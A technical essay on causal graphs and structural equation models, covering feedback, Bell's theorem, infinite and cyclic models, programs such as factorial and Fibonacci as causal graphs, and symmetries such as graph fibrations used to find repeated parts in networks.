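Another commenter wanted to look inside the power supply, which holds its voltage steady by measuring its own output and correcting it. The causes seem to run in a circle. We can remove the circle as we unroll a loop, by giving each moment its own copy of the variables. The voltage at one moment then affects the correction at the next, and no arrow leads back in time.

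Kennaway simulated a simple controller of this general kind, in which the controlled quantity is the sum of the controller's output and an outside disturbance. The output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, although neither acts directly on the other, and only 0.002 with the controlled quantity. Drawing arrows only where correlations were high would therefore add a false arrow between the output and the disturbance and omit the real one from the output to the controlled quantity.

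### Bell's inequality

The objection to treating physics as a causal graph came from a commenter who argued that quantum theory doesn't allow it at microscopic precision. The argument uses Bell's theorem. A source sends one particle to Alice and another to Bob, who are far apart. Alice chooses a measurement X and gets the outcome A, while Bob chooses Y and gets B. Any common cause of the outcomes is in a variable Λ. *Classical causal models for Bell and Kochen-Specker inequality violations require fine-tuning* (2017) gives the probabilities that this graph implies:

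$$P(A,B,\Lambda \mid X,Y) = P(A \mid X,\Lambda)\,P(B \mid Y,\Lambda)\,P(\Lambda)$$

Suppose each person has two possible measurements and every outcome is 1 or −1. If Λ includes all sources of chance, it determines Alice's outcomes a₀ and a₁ for her two measurements, and Bob's outcomes b₀ and b₁ for his. Now consider

$$a_0b_0 + a_0b_1 + a_1b_0 - a_1b_1 = a_0(b_0+b_1) + a_1(b_0-b_1).$$

One of the two brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total is 2 or −2, and its average over many runs can't exceed 2. For suitable pairs of particles, quantum theory predicts an average of 2√2, or about 2.83, and experiments confirm that the average exceeds 2.

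The commenter's conclusion that no causal graph can describe the system is too strong. Wood and Spekkens (2012), in *The lesson of causal discovery algorithms for quantum correlations*, show that graphs with additional arrows can reproduce the results. For example, Alice's measurement might affect Bob's outcome faster than light, or a hidden cause might influence both the choice of measurement and the outcomes. But Alice and Bob can't use any such influence to send a message, so the model's parameters must have exactly the values that hide it. Wood and Spekkens regard this fine-tuning as a reason to reject all these explanations. Kennaway's controller shows that a cause can stay hidden from correlations without coincidence, because the controller actively cancels the disturbance. A defender of hidden influences would need to find something in physics that hides them in a similar way.

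Wentworth replied by changing the nodes. If each node contains the system's entire quantum state, and an equation gives the next state from the present one, then the system has an ordinary causal graph. The commenter answered that this graph is just a chain of states, without the separate parts that Wentworth wanted or the measurements that people make. Wentworth thought that the quantum state does have parts, but that they don't correspond neatly to locations in space. A single node can also be very large, since describing the joint state of just 50 particles with two possible states each can take 2⁵⁰ numbers, about 10¹⁵, and we generally can't divide them into a separate description of each particle. The laws still repeat from one moment to the next, but it is no longer clear that the graph consists of small copies spread through space.

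Other researchers keep the original arrows and change what counts as a cause. *Quantum violation of Causal Friendliness in the instrumental scenario* (Polino, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) lists four assumptions that can't all be true given Bell's results. Quantum causal models drop one of them, that causes work in the classical way. But in thought experiments where one observer measures another as a quantum system, these models conflict with the assumption that every observed event has a single, absolute outcome. Polino and colleagues extended this conflict to a graph in which Alice's outcome can influence Bob's, and in an experiment with photons they exceeded the limit by more than 120 standard deviations. The experiment was a demonstration of principle, because the path of a single photon stood in for the observer being measured.

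These results cast doubt on Wentworth's claim about physics, but not on his graphs of ordinary programs. Engineers design digital chips so that every stored bit has a definite value. The graph of the factorial and the graph of a neural network running on such a chip both describe those values.

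## Causal models with infinitely many variables

A finite causal graph without cycles has exactly one solution for each input. The graph of the factorial program has no cycles either, but it is infinite, and an infinite graph without cycles is not guaranteed to have exactly one solution. In an example from Peters and Halpern (2021), *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, each of the variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on is 0 or 1 and copies the next, so that X₁ = X₂, X₂ = X₃ and so on. This graph has no cycles, but it has two solutions, one with every variable at 0 and one with every variable at 1.

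Computing parents before children works for a finite graph because some variables have no parents. In this chain every variable has a parent, so there is nowhere to begin. If we reverse the chain, so that X₁ is the input and each later variable copies the one before it, the graph is still infinite but the input determines every variable. This works because the reversed chain is well-founded, which means that we can't follow arrows backwards forever. A well-founded model has exactly one solution, even after a hard intervention, because fixing a variable only removes arrows.

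### Variables with a place in time

Ibeling and Icard wanted causal models for situations where nobody knows how many objects there are. One of their examples is a radar screen showing blips from an unknown number of aircraft. We might want to know whether the radar would miss at least one aircraft if there were more than 100. Their model can have a variable for the position of the 77th aircraft, with the value "undefined" if there is no such aircraft.

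Their version of a structural equation model has a countably infinite set of variables, which means that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each variable X has a mechanism f_X, and a time map t assigns it a natural number. The mechanism may use only variables with earlier times. In symbols, for any two assignments of values v and v′,

$$\text{if } v(X') = v'(X') \text{ whenever } t(X') < t(X), \text{ then } f_X(v) = f_X(v').$$

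Variables at the earliest time depend on nothing, so their mechanisms give them fixed values. Those values determine the variables at the next time, and so on. Every variable has a finite time, so we reach it after finitely many stages, even if a single stage contains infinitely many variables. The solution is therefore unique.

A language model that writes text of no fixed length fits this pattern, since each token depends only on earlier tokens and chance. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) treat the text as an infinite sequence in which every token after the end of the text is an end marker. They separate out the chance by adding a random number to each candidate token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. If the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, this reproduces the model's probabilities.

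We can then ask what a given sentence would have been if we had altered the model. Ravfogel and colleagues infer random numbers that could have produced the sentence and reuse them in the altered model. With GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, they found that edits aimed at one behaviour also changed unrelated text. Their answers depend on an assumption about how the model draws tokens. Another method could give the same probabilities, even after any intervention, but different counterfactual sentences.

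### Programs that write each variable once

The programs that Ibeling and Icard compare are Turing machines, called simulation models, that write each variable once. Under an intervention, the machine runs as if the variable's tape square already held the chosen value, and any attempt to write something else there has no effect.

A program can react to the mere fact of an intervention. In their 2018 paper, where programs may rewrite variables, Ibeling and Icard describe one that flips a bit and reads it back. If the bit hasn't changed, someone must be holding it fixed, and the program can then do something that has nothing to do with its normal run. The 2019 paper therefore considers only programs that produce a solution under every computable intervention and meet two further conditions:

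- A program is functional if fixing variables at the values they would have had anyway leaves all the other values unchanged.
- A program is monotone if it has a computable time map in which X comes before Y whenever X influences Y. Here X influences Y if changing X can change Y while some choice of other variables stays fixed.

Ibeling and Icard prove that, with these restrictions, every computable structural equation model has an equivalent program of this kind, and every such program has an equivalent model. This equivalence is the strong kind, which covers all computable interventions. A model is computable if one algorithm can compute any of its mechanisms and another can compute the time map.

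Equations can be turned into a program that goes through the variables and computes each one from its mechanism. If a mechanism depends on an earlier variable that has no value yet, the program computes that variable first. To turn a program into equations, we fix every variable except X and run the program until it writes X. The value it writes is what X's mechanism returns for those settings. We could find this value without reading the code, so for these programs the mechanisms contain only the results of possible interventions.

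Ibeling and Icard (2020), in *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy*, extend the theorem to programs that use random bits.

### Questions that an algorithm can answer

Some questions are no harder with infinitely many variables. Ibeling and Icard give a complete set of axioms for statements about what would happen under finite interventions. According to one axiom, composition, if an intervention makes both B and C true, then C is still true when we make the same intervention and also fix B at true. Another rules out cycles of influence.

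Deciding whether any model makes a given statement true is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. This means a proposed answer is quick to check, but the problem is as hard as any with that property. A statement mentions only finitely many variables, so checking an answer requires only an order for those variables and the values they take under the interventions mentioned.

Questions about one particular model can be much harder. To find out whether X influences Y, we may have to consider infinitely many settings of the other variables, and Ibeling and Icard warn that the question may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. For example, take a program Q and let K be a variable that can hold any natural number. Let Y equal X if Q halts within K steps, and 0 otherwise. We can always compute Y from X and K. But X influences Y only if Q eventually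 halts, and no algorithm can decide that for every program, so we can't always tell which arrows to draw, even with the model's complete code.

Experiments on finitely many variables also can't establish that a chain is endless. If someone confirms that each of X₁ to X₁₀₀₀ copies the next variable, the result fits both a well-founded model in which X₁₀₀₁ is an input and an endless chain like the one at the start of this section. Ibeling and Icard use such a chain to show that an infinite list of causal statements can be unsatisfiable even though every finite part of it is satisfiable.

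### The factorial, indexed by depth and by argument

In the factorial graph of the previous section, the variables have numbers that show how deep the call is. The result rₖ depends on the product pₖ, which depends on the next result, rₖ₊₁. A time map would therefore need

$$t(r_1) > t(p_1) > t(r_2) > t(p_2) > \cdots$$

If t(r₁) were 100, t(r₅₂) would have to be negative. The same thing happens whatever number we start with, so this graph has no time map.

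On the input −1, the argument of call k is −k and the base case never arrives, so the equations reduce to rₖ = −k × rₖ₊₁. If r₁ is c, then r₂ is −c, r₃ is c/2, r₄ is −c/6, and in general

$$r_k = \frac{(-1)^{k-1}\,c}{(k-1)!}.$$

If the results can be fractions, every c gives a solution. If they have to be whole numbers, c must be divisible by every factorial, so c is 0 and the solution is unique. But this solution still describes the program incorrectly, because the program returns nothing on −1.

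Positive inputs can cause trouble too. On the input 3, every solution has r₁ = 6, but the results from call 5 onward can vary in the way just described. If we fix z₄ at false, so that the program misses its base case, p₄ is 0 × r₅ = 0. The equations therefore give an output of 0, but the program runs forever.

The arguments cause no difficulty, because each depends only on the one before. If we keep the arguments and the tests for 0 but leave out the results, we get a well-founded model even of a run that never halts. This model is enough to distinguish the correct program from the faulty one in the previous section.

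Now let the variables be the factorials themselves, one for each natural number, with F₀ = 1 and Fₙ = n × Fₙ₋₁. The time map t(Fₙ) = n works, and the only solution is 1, 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on. One hard intervention on F₃ now covers every input, whereas in the graph indexed by depth we had to change the mechanism in all the calls.

Suppose the input is N and we add an output variable Y = F_N. Each Fₙ affects Y for some value of N, so Y's time would have to be larger than every natural number. Ibeling and Icard (2020) allow this by replacing the time map with any well-order, an ordering in which every non-empty set of variables has an earliest member. We can then put Y after all the Fₙ. Any path backwards from Y either stops at N or reaches some Fₙ and stops within n more steps, so the graph is well-founded and the solution is still unique.

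The program is the same in both cases, so whether its infinite graph is a sound causal model depends on the variables we choose. The sound choice doesn't cover negative inputs, and adding F₋₁, F₋₂ and so on brings back the endless chain. It also doesn't distinguish the recursive program from a loop that multiplies upwards from 1. In the Fibonacci program, indexing variables by argument would merge repeated calls, just as storing results does.

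Another option is to keep the numbering by depth but limit the depth, as memory limits nested calls on a real computer. If the deepest permitted call returns an error instead of calling again, the graph is finite and has one solution for each combination of input and intervention.

### Outcomes without mechanisms

Some systems have no natural well-founded description. In continuous time there is another moment between any two moments, so if each moment has its own variable, we can go back through earlier and earlier variables without end. Dividing time into small steps avoids this, but Peters and Halpern object that someone then has to design approximate equations for each system and check that the step size doesn't affect the answer.

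They propose a generalised structural equation model (GSEM), a function F that gives the results of interventions directly. F takes a context u (the values of the inputs) and an allowed intervention I, and returns a set of outcomes, F(u, I). Each outcome assigns a value to every variable, and the set can contain one outcome, several or none. The only requirement is that the variables fixed by I have their chosen values in every outcome. For a system of differential equations, the outcomes are the ordinary solutions, with suitable conditions at the times of the interventions.

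One example in the paper is a circuit whose capacitor breaks if its charge exceeds 6. With the example's values, the charge at time t is 4 − 4cos(t/2), which passes 6 at about t = 4.2. If an intervention sets the charge to 0 at time 4, the current keeps flowing and the charge later rises to about 9.4. If it sets the current to 0 at that moment instead, the charge never goes above 5.7. The GSEM covers both interventions without requiring a choice of time step.

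GSEMs can also describe some finite situations that structural equations can't. For example, Suzy turns over one of two shells, one of which hides a dollar, and the house then turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over whichever she chose, but her winnings depend on her choice, so no equation can compute them from the final state of the shells. A GSEM can list the outcome of each choice. Ordinary equations would work if we added a variable for her choice, but Peters and Halpern consider this variable redundant because the intervention already describes what she did.

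The drawback of this generality is that a GSEM has no causal graph in general, so methods that rely on one, such as Pearl's do-calculus, don't apply. Reasoning about GSEMs is also harder. In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2022) had to replace one of the usual axioms with a rule of inference to handle infinitely many variables or values. They also note that if an intervention can have infinitely many outcomes, two different models may satisfy exactly the same statements.

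For programs, losing the mechanisms matters more than gaining generality. A GSEM of the summation loop could record how the output changes when someone overwrites the third partial sum. It wouldn't show that the fourth sum is computed from the third, or that every pass performs the same addition, so it couldn't represent a repeated part. Peters and Halpern prove that a GSEM is equivalent to a structural equation model if it has finitely many variables, allows every intervention and satisfies the usual axioms, so in that case we can recover the mechanisms. Even then, the mechanisms are a much shorter description than a list of every intervention and its outcomes.

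### Feedback and cycles

Unrolling in time removes cycles from a system with feedback, as it did for the power supply. The alternative is to keep one variable for each quantity and solve all the equations at once. The two methods can give different answers, as in an example that Ibeling and Icard use. Bea and Cam would each help their neighbour Alf if he were in trouble, but not if the other were already helping. When Alf gets into trouble, both look, see nobody helping him, and set off without checking again.

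We might write this as two equations, where B is true if Alf is in trouble and C is false, and C is true if Alf is in trouble and B is false. If Alf is in trouble, the equations have two solutions, and in each of them exactly one neighbour helps. In the story both help, which matches neither solution. If we instead give each neighbour two variables, one for whether they are already helping when the other looks and one for whether they set off, there are no cycles and only one solution, in which both set off.

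The example also breaks the composition axiom if we ignore time. Both neighbours would help if Alf were in trouble, but Cam wouldn't help if Alf were in trouble and Bea were helping. Time indices remove the conflict, because the conditional about Cam concerns what Bea is doing when Cam looks. But Ibeling and Icard think requiring times for every variable is too strict, since we often don't know a program's internal timing.

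For linear equations, we can say when the methods agree. Let x = cy + 1 and y = cx + 1. We unroll these equations by computing each new pair (x, y) from the previous one, starting with x = y = 1.

| c | Solving both equations at once | Successive values of x (and y) when unrolled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | x = y = 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, … |
| 2 | x = y = −1 | 1, 3, 7, 15, … |
| −1 | any x and y that add up to 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, … |

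Only the process with c = 0.5 converges to a solution. With c = 2 the equations have exactly one solution, but the process moves away from it. *Anchor regression* (2018) gives a general condition for linear systems. With coefficient matrix B and vector of constants ε, the unrolled process converges to (I − B)⁻¹ε whenever the spectral norm of B, the largest factor by which B can stretch a vector, is less than 1.

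Even when the methods agree, the unrolled graph allows more interventions. Suppose c is 0.5 and the process has settled at 2. If we set x to 3 in every later copy, y settles at 2.5, the same value the cyclic equations give when x is fixed at 3. If we set only one copy of x to 3, the next y is 2.5, the x after that is 2.25, and later values approach 2. The cyclic model has a single x, so it can't represent an intervention on only one copy.

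A cyclic model is therefore best suited to questions about the state a system settles into. *From Ordinary Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models* (2013) gives conditions under which the equilibrium states of a system of differential equations form a causal model. The model's arrows show how holding one variable fixed affects the equilibrium values of others.

Much of the theory of cyclic models is about when solutions exist and are unique. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) calls a model uniquely solvable for a set of variables if, with probability 1 over the random inputs, their equations have exactly one solution for any given values of the other variables. *Causal Graphs, Markov Properties and Do-calculus for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) adapts this condition to random processes in continuous time. *Cyclic functional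 causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem* (2025) does not require uniqueness, but it covers only variables with finitely many values and leaves interventions to later work.

A cyclic structural causal model still assigns each equation to one variable, but other models loosen this link. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) introduces a more general class and derives an order among the variables by determining which groups of equations can be solved for which groups of variables. Causal constraints models are even more general, and Peters and Halpern prove that they are equivalent to GSEMs.

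Geiger and colleagues use bubble sort to show how to get from an unrolled program to a cyclic model. Bubble sort goes through a list and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, then repeats until a pass makes no swaps. The unrolled model has a row of variables for each pass, with infinitely many rows and columns so that it covers lists of any length. Variables that a run doesn't need hold a blank value. If the first row is 3, 2, 1, the next is 2, 1, 3 and all later rows are 1, 2, 3.

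They first remove the variables for the comparisons and for the values carried along the list. Then they merge the later copies of each position into one variable that holds its whole history, which for the first position is 2, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Neighbouring positions affect each other from pass to pass, so the merged variables form cycles. Finally, they replace each history with the value it settles on, which gives the sorted list as an equilibrium.

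To find this equilibrium, we need the list that the program started with as well as the condition that another pass would change nothing, because every sorted list, such as 4, 5, 6, meets that condition. The equilibrium values also no longer show that the program used bubble sort, since any correct sorting algorithm would end with 1, 2, 3.

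## What counts as a repeated part

So far we have treated pieces of a graph as copies if they have the same mechanisms and the same wiring. In the factorial program, the first call isn't wired quite like the others, because its argument comes from the input rather than from the previous call. We therefore need a more exact definition of repetition. There are several, and they give different answers for this program.

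### Plates and templates

Statisticians often draw a repeated subgraph once and put a box around it, which they call a plate. Suppose we toss a coin N times, and θ is its unknown probability of landing heads. The full graph has an arrow from θ to each of the N tosses. The short version has one toss inside a plate, with the number N in the corner and θ outside. Buntine, in *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models*, gives the rule for expanding a plate: copy everything inside it N times, number the copies, and copy every arrow that crosses its edge. The short graph then stands for the probability

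$$P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N}P(\text{toss}_i \mid \theta),$$

with one factor for each copy. The tosses share a mechanism but can come out differently. We can also intervene on one copy or on all of them, since fixing the second toss affects only that toss, while fixing θ changes the chances for every toss.

An arrow between two variables inside a plate connects only copies with the same number. For the factorial program, a plate can contain the arrow from the argument nₖ to the test zₖ, but not the arrow from nₖ to the next argument, nₖ₊₁. If we drew an arrow from n to itself inside the plate, every argument would become its own parent. Plates work for copies that don't affect one another, such as coin tosses or patients in a trial, but not for recursive calls, which pass values to one another.

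A relational template allows arrows between copies. *Lifted Representation of Relational Causal Models Revisited* (Lee and Honavar, 2015) describes it as a model that becomes an ordinary causal graph once we list the actual objects and how they are related. In an example from *Relational Structural Causal Models* (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2026), the objects are traffic signals, pedestrians and cars. All the cars share one mechanism. A car brakes if any signal that controls it tells pedestrians to walk, or if any pedestrian in its path is crossing, but a random error reverses the result 20% of the time. In one scene, the first car's parents are a signal and two pedestrians, and the second car's only parent is one of those pedestrians. The cars are still copies, because the same rule determines the parents of both.

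For the factorial program, the objects are calls, and the relation is that one call makes another. The first call's argument is the input, and every other call's argument is one less than its caller's. A call's product is its argument times the result of the call it makes. Arguments depend on arguments and results depend on results, so the template seems to have cycles. Lee and Honavar exclude such templates, but Ejaz and Bareinboim allow them if the expanded graph has no cycles. For example, a template can let a car's braking affect the braking of the car behind it, because two cars can't each be behind the other.

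Ejaz and Bareinboim's lists of objects are finite, so the template gives one graph for each number of calls, and we have to decide what value the last call uses if it needs the result of another call. If we use 1, the usual value for a product of no numbers, the program correctly returns 120 on the input 5 when there are six calls. With three calls, it multiplies 5 × 4 × 3 and returns 60, with no sign of an error. Using an error value instead of 1 would expose the failure.

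A template also makes predictions about unobserved graphs, and these can be wrong even if the template fits every known case. Suppose no car we have seen has more than one signal. Then we can't tell whether cars respond to any "walk" signal or only to an odd number of them. If a new scene has a car with two "walk" signals and no pedestrians crossing, the car brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that data from known scenes can't determine what happens in a new arrangement without further assumptions. Here it would be enough to assume that a car responds only to whether at least one of its signals shows "walk".

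They also trained a model that uses the same small neural network for every car. If the training scenes covered the relevant cases, its estimates of causal effects in a different scene often had about a hundredth of the error of simpler methods. When no car in the training scene had more than one signal, the model did badly on a car with two, but it improved when they added a second training scene. Similarly, testing a program's first six calls doesn't show that the seventh works the same way.

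### Automorphisms

Mathematicians usually call parts of an object alike when a symmetry exchanges them. A symmetry of a graph, called an automorphism, rearranges the nodes while preserving all the arrows. Nodes that automorphisms can move to one another form an orbit. In the earlier example, A and B both copy X, and Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1. Swapping A and B is an automorphism, so A and B form an orbit.

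Arrows alone don't determine which parts of a causal graph are repeated. In the arithmetic example from the first section, A = X + 2, B = 3 × X, and Y is their product. Swapping A and B preserves every arrow, even though they have different mechanisms. We therefore require a symmetry to preserve mechanisms as well as arrows.

Shifting everything in the factorial graph along by one call, so that n₁ moves to n₂, r₁ to r₂ and so on, is not an automorphism. Each arrow lands on another arrow, and no two nodes land in the same place, but nothing lands on call 1, so the shift maps the graph into itself without covering all of it.

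No other rearrangement works either. The first argument, n₁, is the only node without parents, so it has to stay where it is. Its children are n₂, z₁ and p₁. Only p₁ has two parents, and n₂ has three children while z₁ has one, so none of them can swap. The only child of z₁ is r₁, so r₁ stays too. The same argument applies to the children of n₂, and so on through every call. The only automorphism of the factorial graph leaves every node in place, so by this standard the program has no repeated parts.

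This answer is too strict to be useful for programs. If the calls had no beginning and were numbered by all the integers, every shift would be an automorphism. Adding a single node without parents removes all of that symmetry, even though every call after the first still gets its argument in the same way.

### A mechanism with its own region

Rabel and Runge (2026), in *Symmetries and Causality*, attach symmetry to each mechanism instead of to the whole graph. In one example, a factory process has three steps that repeat in order. Shifting time by three steps leaves the process unchanged, but shifting it by one doesn't. To predict the effect of replacing one step with a new version that was tested separately, we need to know which mechanisms stay the same and where each one applies.

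They define a mechanism as a tuple (f, J, H, Pa):

- f is a kernel, which takes the parents' values and returns a probability distribution for the variable. In a deterministic program, it gives one value probability 1.
- J is the region of applicability, the set of nodes that use f.
- H is a group of symmetries, such as shifts in time. For any two nodes in J, exactly one member of H moves the first to the second.
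- Pa gives each node's parents in relative terms, such as "the same variable one step earlier".

The last condition means that if a symmetry h moves node j to h·j, it also moves the parents of j to the parents of h·j:

$$\mathrm{Pa}(h\cdot j)=h\cdot \mathrm{Pa}(j).$$

A model is a list of mechanisms whose regions cover all the nodes without overlapping. We can describe the factorial graph with five mechanisms.

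| Region | Mechanism | Relative parents |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | takes the input | none |
| n₂, n₃, … | subtracts 1 | argument one call earlier |
| z₁, z₂, … | tests for 0 | argument in the same call |
| p₁, p₂, … | multiplies | argument in the same call, result one call later |
| r₁, r₂, … | returns 1 or the product | test and product in the same call |

The first argument has its own region, so it no longer breaks the symmetry of the others. Rabel and Runge do the same for time series by giving the first few steps a separate mechanism that sets the initial state.

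Requiring the symmetries to form a group is too strict, because every symmetry in a group can be undone and must apply to the whole region. If we shift n₂ back by one call, it lands on n₁, outside its region. Rabel and Runge's time series has the same problem, because it starts at time 0 but uses shifts by any whole number. We can fix this by applying each shift only to the nodes it keeps inside the region.

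Gács and Levin's causal nets impose a more serious restriction, that every node may have only finitely many ancestors. This rules out the products and results in the factorial graph. Rabel and Runge deal with an infinite past by cutting it off and choosing values at the boundary. In the factorial graph, we would give the result of some deep call its own mechanism, which could return a chosen number or, as in the previous section's graph with limited depth, an error.

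This notation also distinguishes two kinds of intervention on a repeated part. Fixing only r₃ at 11 gives r₃ its own region and leaves the other results with the old mechanism. If we edit the program instead, we replace f throughout a region. A plate without its shared parameter is the special case where the symmetries exchange whole copies and no arrow runs between copies.

### Graph fibrations

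An automorphism must preserve the arrows into and out of each node, but only the incoming arrows affect the node's value. Suppose again that A and B both copy X, but A has an arrow to Y and B has no children. A and B always have the same value, but no automorphism can swap them.

A graph fibration compares nodes only by their incoming arrows. Let φ be a map from a graph G to a base graph B that sends nodes to nodes and arrows to arrows. Boldi and Vigna, in *Fibrations of Graphs*, call φ a fibration if, for every arrow a in B and every node x in G that φ sends to the target of a, exactly one arrow into x maps to a. This arrow is the lifting of a at x. The nodes of G that map to the same node of B form a fibre.

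In other words, for any two nodes in a fibre, we can pair their incoming arrows so that both arrows in each pair start in the same fibre. In the example above, A and B each have one arrow from X, so a fibration can merge them. Gili, Avila and colleagues describe automorphisms as global symmetries and fibrations as local ones (*Fibration symmetry-breaking supports functional transitions in a brain network engaged in language*, 2024). Nodes in the same orbit can always share a fibre, but a fibre can also contain nodes from different orbits.

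Boldi and Vigna studied what a network of identical processors can compute. All the processors start in the same state and run the same program, and at each step they update their states using the states of the processors that send to them. Processors in the same fibre therefore always share the same state, so no program can elect just one of them as leader. For the same reason, no program can single out one node on Gács and Levin's circle of identical nodes.

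Nodes can share a fibre if their input trees have the same shape. A node's input tree starts with the node at its root, followed by its parents, their parents and so on, with a separate branch for every path. Morone, Leifer and Makse (2020), in *Fibration symmetries uncover the building blocks of biological networks*, give an example from the bacterium *E. coli*. The gene *cpxR* regulates itself, and both *baeR* and *spy* receive arrows from *cpxR* and *baeR*. The input trees of *baeR* and *spy* never end, because the graph has loops, but they have the same shape, so the two genes belong to one fibre and their activity can synchronise.

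Boldi and Vigna show that two input trees in a finite graph with n nodes are the same if their first n − 1 levels below the root match. In an infinite graph, no algorithm can always decide whether two input trees are the same, even if it can list the neighbours of any node. They prove this by treating the possible states of a computer as nodes and arranging the arrows so that an input tree is an infinite path exactly when the computer never halts. So we can't always decide which nodes of an infinite program graph can share a fibre, even if we have the code.

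### The minimum base

The smallest graph we can get from G in this way is its minimum base. To find it, we start with all the nodes in one group. In each round, we count the arrows that each node receives from each group and separate nodes whose counts differ. We stop when a round changes nothing.

The naive Fibonacci program is a good test of what counts as a repeated part. It makes nine calls to compute fib(5), and five of them are base cases that return 1. A causal graph of this computation can have one node for the result of each call, with arrows to the results computed from it.

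| Round | Groups |
|---|---|
| Start | all nine results |
| 1 | five base cases; fib(5), fib(4) and both fib(3)s |
| 2 | five base cases; both fib(3)s; fib(4); fib(5) |
| 3 | no change |

The first round separates nodes with no incoming arrows from nodes with two. The second splits the nodes with two by how many of those arrows come from base cases, which is two for each fib(3), one for fib(4) and none for fib(5). The minimum base has four nodes. For fib(30), the same procedure reduces 1,664,079 nodes to 29.

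This is almost the graph of the program that stores its results, but it also merges fib(1) with fib(2), since both are 1. As in that program, we can no longer change just one of the two calls to fib(3). If we add each call's argument to the naive graph, the two calls to fib(3) no longer share a fibre, even though their values are equal, because one gets its argument from 5 by subtracting 1 twice and the other by subtracting 2 once.

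For a graph with E arrows and N nodes, a simple version of the algorithm takes time proportional to E × N, and a faster one, E log N. *The Graph–Fibrations Home Page* traces the procedure back to a 1964 program for comparing graphs. Researchers in several fields have since rediscovered the idea, so it also appears under names such as equitable partitions and the Weisfeiler–Leman method.

To use the algorithm on causal graphs in general, we have to start with separate groups for different mechanisms. We also have to distinguish arrows that play different roles, such as the two inputs to a subtraction. Input variables have no parents, so their input trees are identical, but we have to keep them in separate groups because they can take different values.

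In *M-Fibration Theory with Applications to Weighted Graphs* (2026), Boldi, Velarde and Makse extend fibrations to graphs whose arrows have weights, including neural networks. Instead of counting arrows, they add up the weights that a node receives from each group. Take a network with inputs x₁ and x₂ and these three neurons:

- h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)
- y = 3h₁ + 4h₂

Neurons h₁ and h₂ have equal incoming weights, so we can merge them into one neuron, h. It keeps those incoming weights, and its outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, so y = 7h. On the inputs 3 and 1, h₁, h₂ and h all equal 5, and y is 35 in both networks.

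We can also add a second output, y′ = 5h₁ + 2h₂. Its weights differ from those of y, but they also add up to 7, so we can merge y and y′ too. The two outputs are equal only when h₁ and h₂ are equal. If we fix h₁ at 0 in the original network, y becomes 20 and y′ becomes 10. The merged network can't reproduce this result, although it gives the right answer whenever we set h₁ and h₂ to the same value.

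### Same value or same mechanism

If a fibration of a well-founded graph respects mechanisms and never puts two inputs in the same fibre, then nodes in the same fibre must have the same value. Such nodes apply the same function to corresponding parents, and corresponding parents are in the same fibre. Those parents have equal values for the same reason, and we can repeat this argument until we reach nodes without parents.

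When the recursive factorial program runs on the input 3, by contrast, its first four arguments are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The arguments after the first all have the same mechanism, but no two have the same value. We therefore expect that a fibration can't merge them, and we can check this against the definition.

Suppose a fibration sends n₁ and n₂ to the same node of the base. The arrow from n₁ to n₂ maps to some arrow into that node. This arrow must have a lifting at n₁, which is impossible because n₁ has no incoming arrows. If n₂ and n₃ shared a fibre, their parents n₁ and n₂ would share one as well, which we just ruled out. For any other pair of arguments, we can step back through the parents in the same way until one of the pair is n₁.

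The tests, products and results can't merge across calls either, since each depends on its own call's argument. If we ignored mechanisms, a fibration could merge z₁ with n₂, because n₁ is the only parent of both. That merger would be useless for describing the program, because z₁ is a truth value and n₂ is a number.

The compressed drawing we want has four nodes, n, z, p and r, with an arrow from n to itself and a cycle between p and r. The map from the factorial graph to this drawing satisfies the lifting condition everywhere except at n₁, where the arrow from n to itself has no lifting. Any other base that folds the arguments into a loop has the same problem, because the loop can be lifted backwards repeatedly, so every argument in its fibre would need an infinite line of ancestors.

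If we remove the first call and let the calls extend backwards forever, the map to the four-node drawing becomes a fibration. All the arguments now share a fibre but still have different values, since each is one less than the argument before. We can't find these values from the base, because its equation n = n − 1 has no solution. The guarantee of equal values fails because the graph is no longer well-founded.

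*Graph fibrations and symmetries of network dynamics* (2014) studies fibrations from a graph to itself as symmetries of a network. Some of them can't be undone, so in general they form a semigroup rather than a group. The one-way shift on the factorial graph is still not a fibration, because it sends n₁, which has no parents, to n₂, which has one. The shift is a fibration on the endless chain in the previous section, where each variable copies the next.

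Fibrations therefore find redundant computations, like the repeated calls in the Fibonacci program, that we could do once without changing the output. The calls in the factorial program aren't redundant, because leaving one out changes the answer. We can only shorten their description. Relational templates and Rabel and Runge's regions are suited to this because they don't require copies to have equal values. A search for nodes that can be merged in a neural network could therefore miss a recursive algorithm completely.

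### Approximate copies

Exact equality is easy to arrange in a program, but measured networks contain errors and trained networks rarely have exactly equal weights. A single extra arrow can destroy an automorphism or split a fibre. *Quasifibrations of Graphs to Find Symmetries in Biological Networks* (2021) presents methods for recovering fibration symmetries despite missing or extra arrows. This makes sense if the data are incomplete, but repairing the factorial graph this way would be a mistake, because giving n₁ a parent would replace the program's input with a computed value.

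Boldi and colleagues allow small errors in the weights instead. For each node of the original graph, they add up the differences between the weights it receives from each group and the corresponding weights in the base. The map's error is the largest of these sums, and the map is an ε-approximate fibration if its error is at most ε.

Exact merging removed no units from the three trained image classifiers that Boldi and colleagues tested. With a tolerance ε above zero, there may be no single best way to group the nodes. In one of their examples, node u has arrows to x, y and z, whose weights increase in steps of 0.2. If ε is 0.1, we can merge x with y or y with z, but we can't merge all three until ε reaches 0.2. Closeness within a tolerance isn't transitive, so whether y counts as a copy of x or of z depends on which pair we merge first. Boldi and colleagues conjecture that finding the smallest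 approximate base is NP-hard, and they use a faster algorithm that doesn't always find it.

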